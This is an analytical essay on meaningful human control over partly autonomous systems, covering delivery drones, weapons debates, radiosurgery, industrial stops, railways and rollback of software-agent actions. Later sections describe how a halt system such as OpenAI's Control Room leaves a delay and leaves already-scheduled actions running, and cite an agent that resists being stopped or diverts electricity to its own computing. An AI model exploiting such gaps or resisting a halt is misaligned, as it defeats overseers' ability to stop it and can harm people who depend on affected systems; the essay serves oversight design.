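# Meaningful human control over partly autonomous systems and the granularity of the controlled process

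## Partly autonomous systems and the demand for human control

Meaningful human control is human control that is good enough for the purpose people demand it for, such as preventing harm or keeping someone responsible. People first demanded it for weapons, and have since demanded it for medicine and road traffic. The demand concerns partly autonomous systems, which carry out some steps of a task without human input while a person, the supervisor, can still influence other steps. Examples are an aircraft on autopilot, an automated chemical plant, and a software agent that sends out its own instructions. Often the supervisor can redirect such a system, changing how it continues, but cannot simply switch it off. Whether the supervisor "controls" it then depends on which process one means and how finely one describes that process.

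In an invented case, a fixed-wing delivery drone is circling over a town. It cannot hover, since its wings hold it up only while it moves forward. The battery has 30 minutes of flight left, and three landing sites lie 10, 18 and 25 minutes away. A flight computer keeps the drone level and circling. A remote supervisor can send it to any site within reach, but no command can keep it in the air beyond those 30 minutes.

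This calculation assumes that there is no wind and that the circle is small enough to leave the distances unchanged. After *t* minutes of circling, 30 − *t* minutes of flight remain, so a site *d* minutes away stays within reach until *t* = 30 − *d*. The farthest site drops out of reach after 5 minutes, the next after 12 and the nearest after 20. Minute 20 is a point of no return, the last moment at which anyone can still prevent a landing outside the three sites.

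What the supervisor controls depends on how the process is described. The supervisor cannot affect whether the drone will be on the ground in half an hour, because it will be in any case, but can choose where it lands, from three sites at first, then two, then one. "The flight" could mean either process. The drone, the battery and the supervisor's powers stay the same, but the controlled process, the course of events over which someone is supposed to have control, changes. This change is partly in individuation, the rule for counting events as the same or different. A landing at the near site and a landing at the middle site are one event to somebody who cares only that the drone comes down, but two events to someone who lives beside the middle site. The change is also partly in granularity, how finely a description divides the process into steps and outcomes.

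### In, on and off the loop

Writers usually describe a person's role in operating a machine in terms of a "loop". Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report that urged a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorted robotic weapons into three categories. Human-in-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force only on a human command. Human-on-the-loop weapons do so under the oversight of an operator who can override them. Human-out-of-the-loop weapons, which others call "off the loop", need no human input. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) gives a version for machines in general: some stop and wait for a person before continuing, some run by themselves while a person monitors them and can intervene, and some run with nobody able to intervene.

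The law relies on these labels. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, report that more than forty government policies in the United States require human oversight of, or involvement in, algorithmic decisions, and the EU AI Act also requires human oversight. Yet a label reveals little about how much the person does. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) distinguishes setups under the label "human in the loop" that range from trivial monitoring, through a single action at the end, to involved interaction. Crootof, Kaminski and Price deliberately define the human in the loop to include people who cannot do what the regulator put them there to do, because the law so often puts people in that position. Human Rights Watch (2013), by contrast, counted some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited.

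Better adjectives could fix that, but a harder problem is that none of the labels means anything until someone names a task. Scharre and Horowitz illustrate this with a toaster and a land mine. Both work by simple mechanical switches and have the human out of the loop once activated, but only the land mine causes concern. Scharre and Horowitz add that a self-driving car may be autonomous in getting from one place to another while a person still picks the destination and perhaps the route.

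Like that passenger, the drone's supervisor gets a different label for each task. The supervisor is in the loop for the choice of site, since the drone keeps circling until an order arrives, but out of the loop for keeping the wings level. If the flight computer is instead programmed to head for the nearest site at minute 19 unless somebody objects, the supervisor is on the loop for the choice of site and still out of it for the wings. It would be odd to treat any one of these labels as the supervisor's real position.

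Crootof and colleagues use elevators to show that whether a human is in the loop depends on how the task is defined. If an elevator's task is to move up and down in response to a request for a floor, no human is in the loop, because elevator operators are gone. If the task also includes deciding when to call the elevator and which floor to go to, the passenger does most of the thinking and the elevator carries out the order. A regulator who wanted a human in the loop would first have to define which decisions the loop includes.

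Such definitions have legal effects. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts "solely automated" decisions that significantly affect people. Crootof and her co-authors, following Reuben Binns and Michael Veale, object that the relevant article covers only the last step. An automated score produced earlier can influence or nearly determine the human's final decision, yet the article may not cover it. They similarly object that the International Committee of the Red Cross, by focusing on the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets, leaves out the people who build or use systems that recommend targets.

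Their own remedy is to look at the whole human-machine system, which for an autonomous vehicle includes engineers, insurers, employers, inspectors and the city officials who decide where the bike lanes go. They accept that a narrower frame is sometimes useful, and object mainly to regulators who adopt one without noticing. The wider frame correctly identifies people whom a regulator might usefully address, but it is too broad as an account of control. Every machine has a "human in the loop" if the system is defined this widely, so the label no longer separates a well-supervised system from a neglected one.

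### Controllers and controlled processes

Safety engineers use a more exact picture, in which the process is a separate element. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe it for System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding hazards in a system and how they could arise. A controller sends control actions to a controlled process and receives feedback from it. The controller has a process model, meaning its beliefs about the state of the process, and a control algorithm that determines the next action. In a human controller, these are a mental model and a set of procedures or decision rules.

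Errors can arise anywhere in this circuit. Leveson and Thomas mention a controller that mistakes a climbing aircraft for a descending one, and feedback that arrives late. At minute 13, the drone has 17 minutes of flight left, so it can no longer reach the site 18 minutes away. If the battery reading on the supervisor's screen lags by two minutes, it shows 19 minutes left. The supervisor picks that site, and the drone comes down a minute short of it, although it could still have reached the nearest site. The supervisor was able to redirect the drone, and the command worked, but the supervisor still did not control where it landed.

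Control loops can also be stacked. In introductory slides on the method, Thomas (2024) shows a human operator with authority over automated controllers, which in turn act on turbines and pumps. The controlled process may therefore be another controller, as *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) explains. The drone's supervisor changes a destination in the flight computer, and the flight computer moves the wing flaps. Engineers call it supervisory control when a person gives a computer instructions from time to time and the computer closes the fast loop by itself. *From Silos to Systems* applies the method to three AI systems: a warning tool for sepsis in premature infants, an automatic insulin doser and a set of image generators. The main concepts carried over, with adjustments for models that have opaque workings and complex outputs.

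Leveson and Thomas hold that the analyst has to decide what the controlled process includes. They call a system "an abstraction conceived by the analyst" and advise engineers to draw its boundary around the parts over which the designers have some control. For a nuclear power plant, the release of radioactive material goes inside the boundary, while the wind that might carry it to a city stays outside, as the city's location usually does.

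The analyst also decides how finely to divide the controlled process. One hazard the handbook lists for commercial aviation is an aircraft coming too close to other objects on the ground. Leveson and Thomas ask what someone would have to control to prevent this, divide it into deceleration, acceleration and steering, and derive ten narrower hazards, including braking that pulls the aircraft to one side. A pilot could keep the broad hazard under control on most days and still have no way to deal with one of the ten.

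Their advice about the boundary suits a designer deciding what to build, but it needs more care when the question is whether a supervisor has enough control. If the analyst puts the choice of site inside the boundary and the battery outside, the drone appears to be under excellent control, but only because the analyst has left out whatever the supervisor cannot affect. The method partly guards against this by beginning with losses, which stakeholders name before anyone draws a boundary and which may involve things the designer does not control. If the town's residents have listed "drone falls on a street", the analyst has to trace that loss to some hazard and cannot quietly leave the battery out.

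### The phrase "meaningful human control"

People asked for human control of weapons before the phrase "meaningful human control" was in use. In 2010 a group of experts meeting in Berlin warned of the loss of human control, and a US Department of Defense directive of November 2012 used the term "human control" in defining semi-autonomous weapons. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, credits "meaningful human control" to Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns against harm from weapons.

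In March 2013 a British minister told the House of Lords that the operation of weapon systems would always be under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on data from its own sensors, and had judged this legal if the control system properly weighed the principles of the law of war. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) responded to this promise by comparing it with the doctrine note. The organisation could not imagine a weapon for which no human had set any mission parameters, so a promise of human control ruled out very little. It called instead for meaningful human control over individual attacks. The operator should have adequate information about the target area, the reasons for suggesting a target and the likely effects. A human should start the attack by a positive action, and the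 people responsible should be accountable for the outcome.

From the beginning, the phrase came with a unit of control, the item that a requirement places under human control. Here the unit was the attack, though people soon disputed how much fighting one attack could include. A few months later, Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) showed why the unit mattered, using the example of an existing munition, the sensor-fused weapon. A commander positions the weapon's search area shortly before launch. The weapon then strikes the first object in that area that matches its programmed parameters, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, which a tractor or a school bus might also match. The commander chooses the area and the moment, but not which object the weapon hits.

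Article 36 (2016) derives the requirement of meaningful human control from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not exercise substantive control. Some control is therefore necessary, and it has to pass a threshold, which the word "meaningful" implies but does not define. Critics found the word vague. Article 36 replied that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until somebody spelled out the elements of control, and that "meaningful" had the advantages of being general and of suggesting human meaning rather than something bureaucratic. The same paper also refers to tests of "sufficiency" for each element, so "meaningful" and "sufficient" differ less than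 they appear to.

The United States used almost the same example of a button-presser to argue against the word "control". Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote a US delegation to the weapons talks as saying that an operator might have meaningful control over every aspect of a weapon system but exercise hardly any judgment over the use of force, by reflexively approving whatever the system recommends. On Article 36's view this operator lacks meaningful control, whereas the delegation thinks the operator has control but exercises little judgment. At least part of this disagreement arises because the delegation was speaking of control over a weapon system and Article 36 of control over an attack.

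As the phrase "meaningful human control" caught on, people tended to use it without saying what was to be controlled. UNIDIR noticed this as early as 2014 and, under the heading "Meaningful Human Control over ______?", urged everyone who used the term to fill in the blank. Roff and Moyes (2016) still put "over what?" first in their list of open issues in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*.

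Debates over American road policy have used the term "human control" rather than "meaningful human control". Firlej and Taeihagh found that the federal Department of Transportation no longer assumed that an automated vehicle needs a human driver, while many states held that a person must keep control and some required safety drivers by law. They distinguish direct control, such as an operator's ability to override the machine, from indirect control, which is the trust one can place in the machine's performance. For someone who relies on indirect control, the process to get right is the car's design and testing, and individual drives need no supervisor.

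Writers on medicine also adopted the phrase "meaningful human control". In *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health*, Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023) searched five databases and an existing collection of AI ethics guidelines. They found 42 health-related documents that used the phrase, all from 2016 to 2021 and more than 80 percent from 2019 or later. When the documents gave conditions for such control, they most often cited "tracing" and "tracking", two ideas from the philosophical literature about how a system's behaviour should connect to human understanding and human reasons. Twenty-eight of the 42 documents discussed the concept in no more than a paragraph or two. Of the 168 passages that the reviewers coded, 146 did not specify when control should take place, and 124 did not mention its purpose.

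## Stopping, redirecting and undoing

Specifying when a person should be in control doesn't specify what that person should be able to do. "Intervening" in a running process covers at least eight powers, which differ in what they leave running. A supervisor may have some of these powers but not others.

### Eight interventions

| Intervention | What the supervisor does | What continues afterwards |
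|---|---|---|
| Preventing a step | Blocks one step that would otherwise happen | All other steps, including other routes to the same result |
| Forcing a step | Makes a step happen that might not have happened | Everything the forced step does not replace |
| Redirecting | Changes which way the process continues | The process itself, towards a different outcome |
| Pausing | Holds the process at a point from which it can continue | Everything outside the held process, such as cooling or a draining battery |
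| Stopping at once | Removes power or permission immediately | Momentum, heat, chemical reactions, messages already sent |
| Stopping in a set order | Shuts the parts down one after another | The parts that keep the others safe, until their turn comes |
| Rolling back | Returns the process to an earlier state | Effects outside the restored state |
| Compensating | Adds a new action to offset an earlier one | The earlier effect, alongside its offset |

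Formal theories of control distinguish precisely between the power to veto an action and the power to command one. Suppose the delivery drone's flight computer is about to head for the nearest site. A supervisor who can only veto can prevent this, leaving the drone circling, but to send it to the middle site, the supervisor must be able to force a step. Vetoes are sometimes enough to determine where the drone goes. If the flight computer only ever picks among the three sites, the supervisor can select one by vetoing the other two, though vetoing all three does not keep the drone in the air.

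Circling is the closest the drone comes to a pause. It postpones the choice of site, but it also drains the battery, so the sites drop out of reach one by one. A perfect pause would leave the supervisor's options unchanged, and few physical processes allow one.

People loosely use "undoing" for both rolling back and compensating. A rollback removes an action's effect, as when someone restores an overwritten draft from a saved copy. Compensation leaves the effect in place and adds something to make up for it, as when a shop that delivered the wrong parcel also sends the right one.

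*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six interventions that go beyond allowing or denying a software agent's request: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. Narrowing removes some of the agent's permissions, which prevents a whole class of steps. Modifying changes the details of an action, which is a small redirection. Deferring holds one action until some condition is met. Escalating passes the decision to a human, who still needs one of the other powers to act on it. None of the six makes an idle agent act, so a supervisor who had them all could keep an agent from sending a wrong invoice but would have to send the correction by some other means.

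### Stopping and redirecting as separate powers

In safety terms, stopping a system means bringing it into a safe state before the harm happens. A safe state is one in which the system can remain without causing the harm the stop is meant to prevent. Cutting the drone's motor over the town ends the flight quickly, but a falling drone is not in a safe state, because it will soon hit the ground. Redirecting requires that the system still has at least two ways to continue and that the supervisor can choose between them.

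A supervisor may be able to stop a process, redirect it, do both, or do neither. The driver of a partly automated car on a quiet road can brake or steer. Staff who supervise some kinds of robotic radiation treatment can stop the machine but cannot steer it, while the drone's supervisor can only steer. A gunner who has fired an unguided shell can neither stop nor redirect it.

How we classify a case depends partly on how long the stop may take. Ordering the drone to the nearest site counts as a stop if a quarter of an hour is soon enough, but if the flight must end within a minute, the drone can only be redirected. The classification also depends on who is acting. A train driver can brake but not steer, while a signaller can set the points and so choose the track. The claim that a system can be stopped is therefore incomplete unless it includes who can stop it, how soon, and what state the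 system will end up in.

### Treatments that staff can only stop

CyberKnife is a robotic arm that treats tumours with many small beams of radiation from different positions. *And say the AI responded?* (Dahlin, 2023), an ethnographic study of hospital staff who work with it, cites a classification of surgical systems that places CyberKnife just below full autonomy. At that level, the robot carries out a complete procedure from a human-approved plan, and the human can only make an emergency stop. The robot must also be able to finish the procedure if the human doesn't respond to a request to intervene.

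A medical physicist at the hospital objected to the word "autonomous", telling Dahlin that people had total control over the machine. The physicist had reason to say this, because preparing a plan can take several days, during which the physicist tells the software what the beams should achieve and what they must avoid. The software can draw on 120 positions around the patient. Dahlin interprets such episodes as people switching between ascribing autonomy to a machine and denying it. A simpler explanation is that the physicist's remark and the classification concern different processes, since "the treatment" includes both the planning, which staff steer in great detail, and the delivery, which they can only stop.

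Laser eye surgery has the same structure. In *Surgery 4.0*, Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026) write that the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye to the machine, and the lasers then cut and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence under supervision. They place this at level 4 on a scale whose top level, 5, has no human in the loop.

The value of being able to stop a procedure depends on the state in which stopping leaves the patient. In small-incision lenticule extraction, a common eye operation, a laser cuts a thin lens-shaped piece of tissue inside the cornea, and the surgeon removes it through a small opening. Suction holds the eye still. If the patient squeezes an eyelid or suddenly rotates the eye, the suction can fail, and the machine immediately switches into a repair mode. *Risk factors and incidence of suction loss during small incision lenticule extraction* cites earlier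 studies in which suction loss occurred at rates between 0.17 and 5.06 percent, and a scheme that sorts these interruptions into five categories by how far the cut had gone.

If the laser is interrupted partway through cutting the cornea, surgeons can redo the cut at once, reprogram it closer to the surface, convert to another technique or postpone the operation. *Clinical outcomes of the immediate reapplication of small-incision lenticule extraction* explains that the suitable option depends on the stage the laser had reached. Some studies found results as good as after an uneventful operation, and another found worse ones. These interruptions were accidental, but a surgeon who stopped the laser on purpose would also be left with a partly cut cornea. Stopping the laser has a different result at each stage, so the surgeon needs to know how far it has got as well as how to stop it.

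In radiosurgery the beam can be switched off at once, which is a safe state for the machine, but the patient's cells repair some kinds of radiation damage while it is off. *The impact of unscheduled gaps and iso-centre sequencing* modelled interruptions for fifteen patients treated with a radiosurgery machine other than CyberKnife. It used a gap of 15 minutes because roughly half of the fast-repairing damage disappears in that time. For CyberKnife, *Radiobiological evaluation considering the treatment time with stereotactic radiosurgery for brain metastases* used log files from ten patients and counted interruptions as part of the treatment time. The longer the treatment took, the less biological effect the same physical dose had on the tumour. One index of how well the dose covered the tumour averaged 98.8 percent under the main assumptions and 94.9 percent with the fastest repair rate tested.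 These figures come from a model of cell repair and do not show that any patient fared worse, but they do mean that a treatment resumed exactly where it stopped is not equivalent to an uninterrupted one.

A stop can also fall between sessions, since many patients receive ordinary radiotherapy as a course over several weeks. In 2021 a ransomware attack shut down radiotherapy at a New Zealand health board for 20 days. Every machine was off and in that sense safe, but gaps of this kind can reduce the chance of controlling a tumour, according to *Compensation for radiotherapy treatment interruptions due to a cyberattack*. In the survey *Managing unplanned radiotherapy interruptions in Italy*, 28 percent of the radiation oncologists always made up for missed doses and 59 percent did so occasionally, most often by raising the total dose. Only 8 percent had a rescue plan ready when treatment began.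 These hospitals could stop a session safely, but if the controlled process is the whole course, they could interrupt it and often had no prepared way to repair the result.

### Stop categories and ordered shutdowns

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. A category 1 stop uses power to bring the machine to rest in a controlled way, then removes it. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest in a controlled way, but leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1.

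A category 0 stop cuts the power and, with it, the means of controlling what happens next. A heavy saw blade may keep spinning for some time without power, whereas a motor used as a brake can stop it sooner. A robot arm holding an engine block might drop it if the power goes and no mechanical brake engages. In a category 2 stop, the motors stay powered and hold the arm still. For the drone, a category 0 stop means a fall into the town. The equivalent of a category 1 stop is to fly to a site, land and then cut the motor, which takes at least 10 minutes.

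A chemical plant needs a sequenced shutdown for a similar reason. The running process holds heat, pressure and reactive material in check, as Perez explains in *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of how law has dealt with stopping dangerous systems. For example, a pump might circulate cooling water around a reactor in which two liquids react and give off heat. If somebody cuts all the power, the pump stops but the reaction continues, and the vessel may overheat and burst. It would be safer to close the feed first, keep the cooling on until the reaction has died down, release the remaining pressure and only then turn off the pump.

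Industrial plants have several layers of protection: operators who respond to alarms, an automatic system that brings the plant to a defined safe state when a reading crosses a threshold, relief valves, and physical containment. In a common design, losing power or signal also triggers the move to the safe state, so the valves must be built to end up in the right position without power. American law also provides for a shutdown "in a safe and orderly manner" when a court halts a dangerous workplace operation.

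On a railway, stopping one train safely includes stopping the next one. Signals limit each stretch of track to one train at a time, and a train that halts unexpectedly may have another coming up behind it. Perez found the old remedy in the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book. The guard of a stopped train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless there was a signal box sooner, and lay small explosive charges on the rail at set distances. The next train's wheels would set them off and warn its driver to stop. Radio, lineside telephones and clips that make the signals show the track as occupied later replaced most of this procedure.

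Railways also limit what a passenger can do by pulling the alarm. On current trains in Britain, the alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Elsewhere it only alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop immediately or continue to the next station, where it is safer to let people out. This makes sense in a tunnel, but passengers may not know that the alarm works this way. At Holland Park on the London Underground in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw no response and could not open the doors, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

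A system that has been stopped must also be able to stay stopped. On 5 July 2013 an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. The hand brakes could not hold the train without the air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain pressure. After that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and the cab's electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. The air leaked away, the train rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. The parked train had appeared safe, but its safety depended on a process that was still running, and the firefighters ended that process when they shut down the locomotive to prevent further harm.

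### Perez's four paradigms

Perez sorts these cases into four paradigms of interruption. In the simple stop, such as an escalator's red button, the danger is visible, anyone may act, and stopping is generally safe. Two others are the sequenced shutdown, as in a process plant, and the networked stop, as on a railway. The last is distributed interruption, as in agentic AI, where systems plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement. The developer, the company using the system and the operator of the computers may each be able to halt part of it while nobody can halt all of it.

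Perez accepts that real cases can combine the paradigms. Even the standard examples do. Some escalators have both a "glide stop" for ordinary use, which slows the steps gradually, and an emergency stop abrupt enough to injure riders. Stopping a train is first a problem of sequence, because braking takes time and distance, and then a problem of the network, because the train becomes an obstacle to the one behind. Perez also presents the series in order of rising difficulty, but adds that a railway is not necessarily harder to stop than a chemical plant, because the difficulty lies in a different place.

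The paradigms work better as answers to four separate questions: whether an abrupt stop itself causes harm, whether stopping in one place endangers something elsewhere, whether the power to stop is divided among several parties, and whether the system can work against the stop. The fourth paradigm combines the last two, since Perez stresses that some AI systems may act against an attempt to halt them. But divided control and resistance can occur separately. For example, an agent on one laptop with one owner might resist, and a payment network that several banks run has divided control but no tendency to resist.

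The drone is easy to classify when the questions are asked separately. Stopping it abruptly is dangerous, one supervisor has the power to stop it, it does not resist being stopped, and other aircraft matter only if they are nearby. Anyone who classed a system simply as "networked" might forget to ask in what order its parts should shut down.

### Which actions a supervisor can undo

For software agents, many of the hardest problems begin after an action has taken place. The agents in question are language models that work through a task by calling tools, such as a web browser or an email account. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four classes by their effect on the world outside its own memory:

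- Actions without effect on the world, such as reading a file, leave nothing to undo.
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse. Creating a file is an example, because deleting it restores the earlier state.
- Compensatable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can produce an acceptable result, such as cancelling a booking for a fee.
- Irreversible actions have no compensation, or only one at a prohibitive cost. Deleting the only copy of some data is an example.

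Zhai and colleagues call the first class "idempotent", which is slightly misleading. In computing, an action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, so deleting a file is idempotent even though it changes the world.

They then define the reversibility ratio of a task *T* as the share of the available tools that fall into the first two classes:

ρ(*T*) = (tools without effect on the world + reversible tools) / all available tools

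Suppose an agent has eight tools for organising a workshop. It can check calendars and compare venues, neither of which affects the world. It can write a draft list of topics, add an entry to the organiser's private calendar and hold a room with free cancellation, all of which are reversible. It can email invitations, for which it can later send a correction, and order printed notebooks, which it can cancel for a fee. It can also buy a speaker a non-refundable train ticket. Two tools have no effect on the world and three are reversible, so the ratio is (2 + 3) / 8 = 0.625.

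The ratio can be calculated before the agent starts, so it is useful for comparing sets of tools. It is a poor measure of how much trouble a particular run will cause, because the email tool counts once whether the agent writes to two people or two thousand, and a cheap ticket counts as much as an expensive one.

Zhai and colleagues also infer that a run of *n* actions should contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ) × *n* that are hard to undo. For 20 actions with the workshop tools, that would be 7.5. This inference needs an extra assumption about how often the agent uses each tool. An agent might easily check calendars and venues 14 times, make three reversible changes, and then send one email, place one order and buy one ticket. Only the last three actions would be hard to undo.

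Their central claim is sounder. If an agent has already taken a compensatable action that conflicts with a new instruction, better planning cannot remove the need to compensate for it. If the action was irreversible, the agent cannot fully satisfy the new instruction. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it gives designers a practical reason to change the tools or the order of work. A designer could choose a printer with free cancellation, or have the agent buy the train ticket last.

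Whether an action counts as reversible, compensatable or irreversible also depends on which outcomes one distinguishes. A second email compensates well for a first one with the wrong date if the organiser only wants the guests to have the right date, but the first email was irreversible if the organiser wanted to keep the workshop secret from one of the recipients. Even creating a file is exactly reversible only if nobody has read it and no program has copied it in the meantime. An engineer who labels the email tool "compensatable" has therefore judged which consequences matter.

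### Rolling back to the right place

When a user changes the instructions halfway through, Zhai and colleagues have the agent find the earliest compensatable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, and go back to the point just before it. They count the loss from a change as what it takes to compensate for actions plus the value of the work thrown away. On their assumptions, going back further than necessary increases both. Going back less far leaves a conflict in place. They tested this rule in 1,008 runs with a language model and simulated tools. The results were as good as those from starting again from the beginning, which wasted 14.6 times as many steps.

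The rule is optimal only if the history has to be cut at a single point. Suppose the workshop agent has compared venues, drafted the topics, emailed the invitations and ordered the notebooks, and the organiser then moves the workshop to the next day. Sending the invitations is the earliest action that conflicts with the new date, so the agent returns to the point before it and compensates for everything since. It corrects the invitations, but it also cancels the notebook order for a fee, even though the notebooks have no date on them. With a finer record of which actions depend on the date, the agent could keep the notebook order.

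*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this with TaskVM, a system in which the user lists the facts an agent should change and those it must leave as they are. For example, postponing a briefing by a day should change the calendar entry and the team announcement but not a flight already paid for. Before a rollback, TaskVM shows the user which steps it can restore and marks the effects it cannot automatically compensate for. In tests, it halted correctly on a pause or stop command in all 36 tasks but restored an earlier state in only 4 of the 6 trials that required it. Two comparison agents had no restore operation and never succeeded in those trials. The numbers are small, but in this system halting was more reliable than undoing.

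A saved state can also be a bad place to resume. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, describe an agent that saves an approved version of a document and later saves an experimental edit that fails a check. If a tool then breaks down, restoring the newest version brings back the faulty edit. If the agent instead lost its connection while making a payment, repeating the action could pay the bill twice, because the first payment may have gone through. Like the eye surgeon whose laser has stopped, the supervisor first has to find out which steps took effect.

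### Output and effects

Halting an agent does not by itself cancel what it has already started. Perez points out that scheduled tasks and instructions already sent remain, and that a clean stop has to close each of them. A language model produces only text, so when it "sends" an email, it writes a request that an ordinary program with access to the account carries out. That program, or a later one, can keep running after the model has stopped.

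TaskVM's pause freezes the agent at the boundary of the current step. If the model was proposing an action, the system discards the proposal so that it doesn't carry out an outdated plan after the user has changed the goal. Yang and colleagues note that pausing does not reverse any action the system has already dispatched.

The same distinction applies to stopping models on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes the company's central system for tracking and stopping research jobs, and reports that a job's model output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that a monitoring system first sends Control Room the job's identity. When the job next requests model output, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses. The delay arises because the system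 stores permissions briefly instead of checking them afresh on every request. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay.

Suppose that at 8:50 an agent in such a job tells an outside mail service to send a message at 9:00. A supervisor halts the job at 8:55, and by 8:56 the model can produce no more output. The message still goes out at 9:00 unless somebody cancels it at the mail service, because the halt stops only the model's output. An agent that issued one instruction a second could also issue up to 35 more before the halt took effect.

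If Control Room fails, it refuses all requests until it works again. This is sensible for a research job, because a model that produces nothing is usually in a safe state. It would be a poor rule for a model halfway through shutting down a chemical reactor, because if the model stopped, nobody might close the next valve. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity to its own computing, taking a country's desalination plants out of service. Halting the agent would end the diversion, but the plants would take days to return to capacity, and the people who depend on them would need water in the meantime.

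## What a supervisor controls by redirecting

A supervisor who can redirect a process but not end it plainly controls something, though it is hard to specify what. The delivery drone will be on the ground within half an hour whatever anyone does. Suppose the supervisor orders it to the nearest site and it lands there. Four claims about this landing are each plausible:

1. A person controls an event only if that person can make a difference to whether it occurs.
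2. The supervisor could make no difference to whether the drone came down.
3. The supervisor could make a difference to whether the drone came down at the nearest site, and controlled this.
4. The drone's coming down and its coming down at the nearest site were the same event.

These claims cannot all be true. Claims 1 and 2 imply that the supervisor did not control the drone's coming down. By claim 3, the supervisor did control its coming down at the nearest site. If these were the same event, as in claim 4, the supervisor would have both controlled it and not controlled it.

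Dropping claim 1, the only one that offers a theory of control, would still leave a contradiction, because claims 2, 3 and 4 already imply that the supervisor both could and could not make a difference to whether the same event occurred. The problem must lie in how the claims pick out the event, an issue philosophers of causation have debated for decades.

### One landing or two

Some philosophers take a coarse view of events. Donald Davidson at first held that events are the same if they have the same causes and effects, and later accepted W. V. Quine's proposal that they are the same if they fill the same region of space and time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003) explains that on a coarse view, John's saying "hello" and his saying "hello" loudly may be a single event. The drone made one descent along one path, so claim 4 is true on this view.

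Jaegwon Kim distinguished events more finely, by their object, property and time. On his view, coming down and coming down at the nearest site are different properties, so two events took place together and claim 4 is false. Alvin Goldman treated human actions the same way. For him, pressing a key and sending the drone to the nearest site would be two acts, even if the supervisor did both with one movement of a finger.

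The main argument for the fine view is that the supposedly single event seems to have conflicting causes. John's tension made him say "hello" loudly, but he would have said "hello" anyway. Similarly, the drone came down because its battery was draining, but the battery did not determine where it landed. The supervisor's order sent it to the nearest site but was not the reason it came down. One event cannot both have and lack the same cause, so there must have been two events.

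Davidson answered that such examples concern explanation, which works only under a suitable description, whereas causation holds between events however they are described. One could treat "controls" like "explains". The supervisor would then control the single landing under the description "coming down at the nearest site" but not under "coming down". This removes the contradiction but makes control relative to a description.

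The fine view has problems too. Peter Achinstein pointed out that emphasis alone can change a causal claim: Socrates' drinking *hemlock* at dusk caused his death, but his drinking hemlock *at dusk* did not. If every such difference requires another event, each shift of emphasis adds one. A more awkward problem for the drone example is that Kim's events include a time. The middle site is eight minutes farther away than the nearest one, so an order to go there would have brought the drone down later. If that would have been a different event, the supervisor could make a difference to whether the actual coming down occurred, and claim 2 is false. To keep claim 2, one has to speak of the drone's coming down at some time in the half hour, which seems more like a fact about the half hour than an event.

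The coarse view leaves a similar question open, because agreeing that there was just one landing does not settle where that landing could have happened. *Events and Their Counterparts* (McDonnell 2015) separates the question of how many events occupy a region from the question of what the same event could have been like in other circumstances. If the drone's actual landing could have happened at the middle site, it would have occurred whichever site the supervisor chose, and claim 3 is false. If it could only have happened at the nearest site, claim 2 is false.

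### Facts and contrasts

Perhaps people control facts rather than events. Jonathan Bennett and D. H. Mellor took causes and effects to be facts, which can be distinguished as finely as the statements that express them. That the drone was down within the half hour is one fact, and that it was down at the nearest site is another. The supervisor could have prevented the second but not the first, and we can say this without having to count landings.

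Facts also suit safety, because people often want control in order to prevent something. Mellor's example is a climber, Don, who does not die because he does not fall. It is odd to call not falling an event, but it is a fact that Don did not fall, just as it may be a fact that no drone landed on a street. The usual objection is that facts are too abstract to push anything. Bennett replied that objects such as elbows do the pushing, and that causal statements need not be about whatever pushes. Similarly, the supervisor determines which facts result, even though the motor and wings move the drone.

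But saying which fact a supervisor controls does not specify what the alternatives were. At minute 3 the supervisor can send the drone to any of the three sites. At minute 15 the drone can reach only the nearest, and the alternative is to send no order and let it come down somewhere else in the town. At both times the supervisor controls whether the drone lands at the nearest site, but someone who lives beside that site and wants the drone to land safely elsewhere could usefully telephone the supervisor only at minute 3.

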